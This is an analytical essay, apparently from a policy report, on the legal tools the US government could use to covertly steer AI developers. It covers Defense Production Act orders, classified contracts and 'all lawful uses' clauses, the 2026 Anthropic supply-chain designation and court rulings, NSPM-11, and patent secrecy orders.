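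So the letter would probably have become known eventually, through an employee or a filing, but perhaps not until after the launch it had delayed. The department might not need to send a letter now. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the Anthropic letter, set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If a developer takes this hint and quietly postpones a model, there will be no letter for anyone to leak.

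## Defense production powers

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets officials make a company supply something, and supply the government first, whereas export controls let them stop a company from supplying it. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could turn civilian factories to military work. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act originally contained seven kinds of power, and Congress let four expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The surviving parts are Title I, which lets the government issue commands to companies, Title III, which provides loans and purchases, and Title VII, which contains general powers such as demanding information. Loans and purchases can't compel a company to act, so Titles I and VII matter more for covert redirection.

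### Priority for defense orders

Section 101 lets the president require a company to perform defense contracts before its other work. An agency does this by placing a rated order, a purchase order that the supplier must normally accept and fill before others. Under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, the president need only deem the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's workhorse and says the government regularly uses it for defense purchases, including software and IT services. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with an AI developer, the developer would serve the Pentagon's requests first, using the same model everyone else uses.

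A company that willfully refuses an order commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large laboratory, but the threat of prison could deter its executives. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

Section 707 protects suppliers that comply with an order. Their other customers can't win damages for a delay the order caused, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Obeying is therefore much safer than refusing, and if the government was wrong about the law, the displaced customers bear the losses.

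The priority power in section 101 doesn't extend to employment contracts. The government can use it to order a laboratory to do a job, but not to keep an engineer from quitting over that job.

### Allocation of materials, services and facilities

Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever terms he thinks the national defense requires. This means he can decide who gets what, rather than only moving one purchase up the queue with a rated order. The government used this power during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, and during the Covid-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Otherwise it has barely used the power since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. A data center is a facility and rented computing is a service,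 so on its face the wording covers both.

Congress barred the president from using section 101 to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting that market. AI chips are a material, but because this limit mentions only materials, a government lawyer could argue that it doesn't protect customers who rent chips as a service.

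Section 101 also does not require the president to publish the finding. But the next section of the Act, which forbids hoarding, requires the president to publish every designation of a scarce material in the Federal Register. If the president designated AI chips as scarce, every laboratory could read about it that week, whereas an order allocating those chips under section 101 could go privately to the few companies that own them.

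### Demands for information

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a letter may be enough. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* also grants powers to inspect property and take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the inquiry's purpose and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data.

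President Biden used this power for AI in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs, who held the resulting model weights, and how the holders protected them. Developers also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any existing model had used. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Republicans had attacked even this reporting duty as overreach, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

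The 2023 threshold was public, but companies' answers could be kept confidential. Section 705 forbids disclosing information obtained under it if the president deems the information confidential or the company requests confidentiality. The president can lift this protection only by determining that secrecy would harm the national defense.

The prohibition most naturally applies to officials who receive the information, but the criminal penalty applies to "any person" who willfully violates the clause. A bold lawyer could conclude that a laboratory would commit a crime by publishing its own answers once the president had deemed them confidential. This reading would use a clause that protects companies' trade secrets to silence the companies, and officials would have good reason not to publicize it. Even then, the clause covers the information supplied, so a laboratory could still argue that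 it was free to reveal the demand itself.

### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defense against antitrust claims. AI laboratories could use such an agreement to pool chips for a military project or to coordinate their response to a theft of model weights. They might also agree to delay a dangerous capability, which rivals would normally hesitate to discuss.

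The president must first find a possible direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 11, 2026, memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in which President Trump made a finding in those terms. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported on June 16 that the war with Iran had strained American munitions reserves, including interceptor missiles. The government used an old statute to respond to a security shock, and within a week outsiders could read the finding and question whether the shortage justified it.

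The existence of an agreement among AI companies would also be hard to hide. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must publish a finding in the Federal Register that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the same purpose. Officials can still close meetings on classified subjects.

### The expiry date

As of December 5, 2026, most of the Act's powers are due to expire on December 11. They lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them in November until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2 moved the expiry to December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) and the draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's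 *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not passed another funding measure, although senators expected a further stopgap lasting into February or March. Congress could extend the Act in the same bill, as it did in September.

Some of the powers would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists sections 707 and 708 among the provisions with no expiry date. Section 705 is not on that list, but its text lets the president demand information for two years after the Act ends, so lawyers could disagree about whether that power would continue. A company that disobeyed an order on December 10 could still be prosecuted after the lapse.

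A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and let presidents use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new limit might do little to restrict the use of Title I in AI cases, because officials could cite the cyber emergency declared in 2015, which is still in force.

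### The February 2026 threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to use the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's contract terms by that Friday. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. No resulting order under the Act is publicly known, and the Pentagon later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile that label with an order under the Act, which would rest on the premise that the military could not do without Anthropic's technology.

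Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, a far more coercive power than the one Biden had used. He argues that the legality of such an order would depend on whether the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude on new terms or a Claude that Anthropic had retrained.

### The existing model on new terms

Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the contractual restrictions on its use. The government would say this is the same product, since the weights and abilities are identical and only the contract differs. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

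If the government relied on its priority power, the Commerce Department's regulations would initially help Anthropic, because they let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the department can direct otherwise, and its secretary answers to the same president as the defense secretary. The allocation power is a better basis for the government, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks that broad wording arguably favors the government, but Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the Act applies to AI, said neither side had a "slam dunk".

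Anthropic's constitutional argument would be weak here. An order about contract terms would not change what Claude writes, so the company would have to argue that selling to a customer whose plans it opposes is a form of speech.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument from the Act's purpose. Congress wrote the Act so that a supplier's commercial preferences would not determine what the armed forces could get in a crisis. Every rated order already overrides a company's promises to somebody else. Companies that sell shells to the army don't choose the targets, and it seems odd for a vendor to forbid a military use of AI that Congress has not forbidden. Biden's order also treated AI as within the Act's scope, which makes it harder for a developer to claim that Congress never meant the Act to cover its industry.

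This argument is strongest for access to a finished model. It would be more persuasive if Congress had decided which military uses of AI to allow. Without such rules, "lawful" includes many uses that legislators have never considered.

### A retrained model

Dropping the contract terms might not satisfy the Pentagon, because Claude's training also leads it to refuse some requests. The government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude not to refuse them. That order would require the company to make something new, and Rozenshtein considers the government's position weaker in that case.

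Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the view that the government can use the Act to make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress wanted this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulations tend to support Baker, since by default a supplier may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. The government would point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes work on the development of a critical technology item. That definition could cover retraining Claude, but it is so broad that it could also cover nearly any engineering project the government might want.

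For this reason Anthropic could invoke the major-questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers. The government could reply that one order to one laboratory is hardly extraordinary, and that Congress plainly wrote this statute to direct private companies. That describes the order fairly, but the interpretation behind it would let the president tell any capable company to invent a product. Still, Anthropic couldn't rely on the doctrine alone, because only three justices, less than a majority, applied it in the tariff case.

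In 2015 and 2016 the FBI made a similar demand when it asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of the cases. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a statute that fills gaps in court procedure. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something contrary to its product's design.

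Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question that no court has settled. If choosing how a model answers is like editing a newspaper, the order would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could respond that nobody would mistake the output of a private military model for Anthropic's opinions. That argument would fail if the company also had to offer the retrained model to the public.

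If officials demanded a copy of the weights, Anthropic could also point out that Congress ended the president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act in 1953. An allocation order that transferred the weights permanently would look very much like a requisition.

Rozenshtein expects that a lab facing a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. A threat gives the company less to challenge in court. Hegseth didn't need to win a case if uncertainty alone made Anthropic give in. Anthropic's resistance is some evidence against premise 4, that companies would comply and stay silent, but it seems to have been unusual, since other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

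### Taking chips from a training run

The government could affect a model without making any demand of the laboratory that builds it. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI, to train a model for 90 days, a total of 9 million accelerator-days. On the first morning, the Pentagon places a rated order with the cloud provider for 40,000 of the chips. With the remaining 60,000, the run takes 150 days.

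The delay depends on when the order arrives and how long it lasts. These invented figures assume that training speed is proportional to the number of chips, which is only roughly true.

| What happens to the 40,000 chips | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| The laboratory keeps them | 90 days |
| The Pentagon takes them from the first day until the run ends | 150 days |
| The Pentagon takes them after day 30 and until the run ends | 130 days |
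| The Pentagon takes them for the first 45 days only | 108 days |

The laboratory could instead keep its schedule and train a smaller model. With 60,000 chips for 90 days, it would have 60 percent of the computation it had planned. The public would see the model launch on time and wouldn't know that a better one had been possible.

The provider would know about the order, because rated orders must be marked as such. At a minimum, its lawyers and the staff who assign chips to customers would probably have to know. The laboratory would notice at once that 40,000 chips were missing and would demand an explanation. Section 707 makes the order the provider's best defense against a claim for breach of contract, which gives the provider a strong reason to tell the laboratory the truth. But it might prefer to refund some money and blame a power shortage, particularly if the order were classified.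 Other customers would probably notice at most a tighter market for chips, and a rival laboratory might gain a two-month lead without learning why.

A rated order is also an unreliable way to slow a particular laboratory, because the provider might fill it with spare chips or take chips from another customer, such as a bank or a film studio. To be sure of the effect, officials would need an allocation order or a provider whose chips nearly all serve one developer. If the laboratory owned its data center, officials would send the order directly to the laboratory, and no outside supplier would need to know. But a laboratory that doesn't rent out its chips could object that it doesn't provide that service, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

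The Act itself does little to keep rated orders secret. Its confidentiality clause covers information gathered under section 705, and section 101 does not forbid a supplier from discussing an order. To keep an order secret, officials would have to classify it or get the provider to agree to secrecy in a contract. Congress might still learn something about the order, because a committee of federal agencies reports on the use of Title I.

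### When officials would need a secret reading

In this example, the order diverting the chips would be secret, but officials wouldn't need a secret legal interpretation to issue it. The Act's public definition of "national defense" includes military production, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and directly related activities. A Pentagon project that needs 40,000 chips clearly fits that definition, and renting out chips is a service in the ordinary sense of the word. Premise 3, that officials can interpret existing powers to cover frontier AI, is therefore much easier to defend for compute than for models.

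Presidents have also publicly stretched the meaning of "national defense." Biden used Title III to support clean energy technology, and in April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas transmission and storage were essential to national defense. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition" under both parties. Both measures were subsidies, which companies rarely sue to stop, so they prove little about what a court would let the government order companies to do. But a lawyer writing a broad opinion about AI could cite them as precedents.

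A secret reading would be more useful if officials wanted the chips to go unused. Suppose they feared that the finished model could break into banks, and the Pentagon had no use for the chips. "National defense" would have to include stopping a private company from building something, and "allocate" would have to include giving the chips to nobody. The government could argue that the definition of national defense includes homeland security and that the president may allocate facilities on any conditions he likes. But the Act's opening findings describe the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes", and in the Korean War the government kept copper from civilian factories because it wanted the copper for weapons.

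A court that saw this theory might well reject it, which would give officials a motive to keep it in a classified opinion. They could also avoid the legal problem by ordering the 40,000 chips and finding a defense use for them.

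## Classified contracts and pressure on suppliers

The government can also redirect an AI developer by becoming its customer. Officials then need neither an emergency nor a bold reading of a production statute, because the company has agreed to the terms. If some of the terms are secret, the public learns at most that the company has won a contract.

### What a contract can hide

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into more of the department's work. Outsiders could learn the supplier, the maximum price and a stated purpose broad enough to cover almost any use of AI. The statement of work, which describes the job to be done, can be classified even when the contract is public.

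Suppose that, under a similar agreement, a laboratory receives a classified task to build a model that can break into foreign power grids. Forty of the laboratory's best researchers move to the project, and its next public model comes out two months late. No official ordered the delay, and the researchers have signed agreements not to discuss their work.

The Pentagon uses special access programs for its most sensitive work. These programs limit information to a list of approved people, and an ordinary security clearance is not enough to get on the list. Even the existence of some programs is secret. The defense secretary normally reports on them to the defense committees of Congress each year, but he can waive the full report for a particular program and inform only the committees' senior members.

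Congress also lets the Pentagon make research and prototype agreements, known as "other transactions", outside most procurement rules. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was one of these. Such agreements attract companies that dislike government paperwork, and they let both sides negotiate how the Pentagon may use the product. But there may be no standard clause that an outsider can look up to learn what the government is allowed to do with a model.

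USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending, leaves out classified contracts and shows Pentagon awards only after a 90-day delay. It can also miss developers that sell through other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. A search for Anthropic's name might find little of this work.

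### How a secret opinion changes "all lawful uses"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The executive branch's own lawyers decide what officials treat as lawful, so the provision is a weaker limit than it sounds. If OLC concludes in a classified opinion that officials may do something new, the supplier has in effect agreed to that too, without any change to the contract.

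Suppose a developer signs an "all lawful uses" contract in March, after its lawyers read the public statutes and conclude that the military can't search Americans' private messages in bulk without a court order. In September, a bombing kills hundreds of people. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, already holds many Americans' messages that it intercepted while watching foreigners, and it wants a model to read all of them.

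Government lawyers looking for a way to allow this turn to a definition in Pentagon rules that, from 1982 to 2016, counted information as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use. In a classified opinion, OLC reasons similarly that a message has not been searched until a person reads it. The model is therefore allowed to read every message and pass one in a million to an analyst, and the NSA starts using it this way in October.

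The supplier may hear nothing about this, because it has no amendment to sign and the model is already running on government computers. Anthropic was in that position with Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found that the company's usage limits for the Pentagon were purely contractual and that it had no technical way to enforce them. Anthropic also couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that a monitoring system gave each one.

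If the NSA needed help tuning the model, a few engineers with clearances might receive a classified task and an assurance that government lawyers had approved it. They might not be allowed to show the task to their company's general counsel.

"Lawful" in a contract means what the law really permits, so the government would be breaking the contract if OLC was wrong. But the supplier would have to discover the breach and then get a court to hear the case. Since 1876 the Supreme Court has refused to let people sue over secret contracts for spying. In 2011, in a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, it granted no relief to either the Pentagon or its contractors because a full trial would have exposed military secrets.

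A supplier would do better with a clause that names the forbidden use, such as "no mass surveillance of Americans". OLC could reinterpret every surveillance statute without changing that promise. Officials could still decide privately that a model reading messages isn't "surveillance", and the supplier would have no way to check. But they would have to reconcile that decision with the plain wording they had agreed to.

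### Anthropic's two refusals

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon allowed officials to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding.

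In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also wrote that AI allowed surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he was right, the "all lawful uses" clause would permit that surveillance even without a secret legal opinion.

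At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the clause. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and also to label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday, February 26.

At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that wider ban.

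Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The excerpts it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and listed laws that intelligence work had to follow, including FISA and Executive Order 12333. OpenAI said the contract referred to the law as it stood at signing, so later changes couldn't loosen the limits. That would help if Congress passed a new statute, but probably not if OLC reinterpreted an old one, because OLC would say the statute had always meant this. Yoo reinterpreted FISA this way in 2002. Under the opinion that Senator Whitehouse disclosed, a president can also depart from Executive Order 12333 without changing its text. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, which is closer to the kind of clause Anthropic had wanted.

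Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, wrote a memo on March 2 calling the company an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day and sued on March 9.

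### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Both let an agency exclude a supplier to protect government systems from sabotage, but differences in their wording affected the results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
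| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Ordinary federal courts, unless the secretary has limited disclosure | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | A district judge struck the designation down | The appeals court upheld it, 2–1 |

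Under either statute, the agency must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Section 3252 allows much more secrecy. The defense secretary may withhold the basis for an exclusion if he finds that disclosing it would endanger national security more than withholding it. If he withholds it, the supplier can't challenge the exclusion in federal court or through the usual protest procedure for lost contracts, and he has to tell the affected parties only what is needed to carry out the exclusion. A company could therefore lose its defense work without learning why. The secretary must still notify committees of Congress and explain which milder measures he considered.

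Section 4713 gives the supplier more information, but the agency can omit from its notice anything it must protect for national security. The notice also stays confidential until the agency decides, so a company could spend weeks answering an accusation that its customers and investors don't know about.

Hegseth used little of this secrecy. He announced the designation on social media, and the government later filed its whole record on the public docket. Anthropic could fight effectively partly because he had been open. If a secretary had quietly threatened to exclude the company and withheld his reasons, Anthropic would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

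### What the courts decided

On March 26, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic would likely prove that the government had punished it for public criticism, violating the First Amendment. She also found it likely that officials had wrongly denied the company a hearing and that the designation was unlawful. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

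In her final judgment of August 27, Lin reached the same conclusions on a fuller record. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael claimed that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had dropped its suggestion that the company could tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that Congress had aimed section 3252 at hidden sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

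The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that judges should be reluctant to manage how the military gets AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

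Lin had read similar events differently. The refusals that the government cited to her occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a conversation with another vendor. But before the government imposed any penalty, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

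The wording of section 4713 does give the government more latitude, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The appeals court's view of the motive is harder to accept, because Hegseth and Michael both complained in writing about Anthropic's public statements. The court's reasoning about risk could also apply to every developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description fits every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk.

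Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might get them excluded.

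For now, the section 4713 designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment bars the wider penalties. The government had appealed her March injunction, but in August that appeal was on hold until the Washington court ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

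The public ban also did not accurately reflect what the government was using. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just called the company a threat.

### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, 2026, President Trump made several of the Pentagon's demands standing policy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a directive better known as NSPM-11, covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work.

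Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that military personnel depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is easy to defend, since nobody wants a vendor to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. It might also have changed little for Anthropic, because Lin found that the company already couldn't alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. But the rule could delay a vendor trying to fix a dangerous flaw quickly.

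NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The provision also covers subcontractors. The directive doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, and its policies are broad. One is that AI systems should be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. An official could argue that a company violates this policy each time it trains a model to refuse certain military requests. To keep its contracts, the company might then train its next model differently, and the public would have no reason to connect the change with the directive.

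Agencies can make exceptions of up to one year where national security requires them. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but NSPM-11 does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public. A company relying on a one-year exception would have a strong reason to cooperate with the agency when the exception came up for renewal.

The directive also bars the agencies it covers from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That ban has the same weakness as the contract clause, because a secret opinion can lead the government to treat more surveillance as lawful. No one can enforce the ban in court, because NSPM-11 states that it creates no legal rights.

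NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3. It is not publicly known whether officials met the deadline. The annex might contain only technical details about weapons and intelligence systems, or it might also explain what counts as a pattern of misconduct. Companies could then lose contracts under a standard that most of their staff are not allowed to read.

### Who should set the limits

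The Pentagon has a good argument that a vendor shouldn't set military policy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can do much about a private company's usage policy. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, says a supplier should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The worry becomes serious once the military has built its systems around one company's model. Michael claimed that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call during an operation to request an exception to one of its limits. If the company proposed this, officers could reasonably object.

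However, a company does not take command of the military by declining to sell it something. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors without such concerns. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon could have protected its control of military policy by letting the contract end. The designation and the ban on contractors went much further and put pressure on companies that had no part in the dispute.

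This kind of pressure can also take the place of legislation. Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI to analyze huge amounts of data about Americans. If it debated the question, members would have to vote, and opponents could use that vote against them at the next election. The Pentagon could get much the same result as a law permitting the analysis by making every AI supplier accept "all lawful uses" and then asking its own lawyers what the old statutes allow. A vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a vote in Congress, since the vendor is also unelected, but it made the question public, which a signed contract would not have done.

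The argument for deferring to elected officials is much weaker when a use of AI rests on a classified legal opinion than when the opinion is public, because voters can't judge officials on an interpretation they have never seen.

### Would a supplier comply and stay silent?

Anthropic did neither of the things that companies would do under Premise 4, although it had a lot to lose. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that it could lose at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by billions of dollars. Trade associations and employees of rival laboratories filed briefs supporting it.

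The Pentagon made its demand openly, during an unclassified negotiation, so Amodei could publish his refusal without committing a crime. If Hegseth had made the same demand in a classified task order, Anthropic could still have refused the work, but might have had to do so without telling anyone why. Anthropic was also unusual among leading developers in refusing.

Premise 4 is most plausible where a supplier has already accepted "all lawful uses". The supplier then complies with a new secret opinion by continuing to perform its contract. Because it doesn't know about the opinion, it has no chance to disclose it or refuse to comply, even if its executives are as brave as Amodei.

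The appeals court's ruling also makes open refusals less likely. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but a smaller laboratory with one large government contract would probably draw the same conclusion and might accept the clause before anyone threatened it.

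## Secrecy orders on inventions and research

A classified contract binds only the company that signed it, but two laws can make research secret even if the researcher has no government contract. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid inventors to disclose inventions they have tried to patent. The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever created it. Neither law mentions AI, so officials would have to interpret them broadly to cover most of an AI laboratory's work.

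### How a patent application becomes secret

A patent applicant must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. The Patent Office normally publishes that description, which could reveal military technology, such as a better torpedo, to an enemy. The government issued its first secrecy orders during the First World War and revived them in the Second, and the 1951 Act made them available in peacetime.

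The Patent Office screens every application. If it thinks publishing a private invention might harm national security, it shows the application to the defense agencies. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the commissioner of patents to issue a secrecy order if one of those agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security". The applicant receives a notice but may never learn the reason. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The applicant can appeal to the commerce secretary.

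Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention, or "material information" about it, faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor can also lose the patent and any claim to compensation. Seeking a foreign patent for an invention made in the United States requires a license in the first six months after the U.S. filing. If the invention is under a secrecy order, the agency that requested the order must agree to the license.

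The inventor can ask that agency for compensation. If they can't settle, the agency pays at most 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. It is hard to prove how much a product would have earned if it never reached the market. A 1980 House report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real" (quoted in Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

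Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, and few go to private inventors. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the Patent Office's figures up to 2024. Hansen's *Your patent sucks* (2026) gives the total number of orders in effect for 2025 and the number of private inventors who received orders. Hansen has been a patent attorney for more than 25 years and has never had a client receive one. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article with later updates, gives the numbers of new and lifted orders for 2025, which are consistent with the change in the total in effect.

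| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

The Navy and the Air Force asked for most of the new orders in 2024. These figures don't include the subjects of the inventions, so outsiders can't tell how many concern AI.

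### A classified list and an untested law

Patent Office screeners use a classified list of sensitive technologies. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the 1971 version, which included solar generators, inflatable boats and any weapons system whose components produced "a unique result or results". When officials released the 2009 version, they blacked out almost everything below the headings, one of which was "Computers". Nestor points out that Britain released its 2008 list with few redactions, which makes the American secrecy look excessive.

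The list is closer to an unpublished policy than to a secret legal interpretation. But an agency must also interpret the phrase "detrimental to the national security," and the Act doesn't require it to publish that interpretation.

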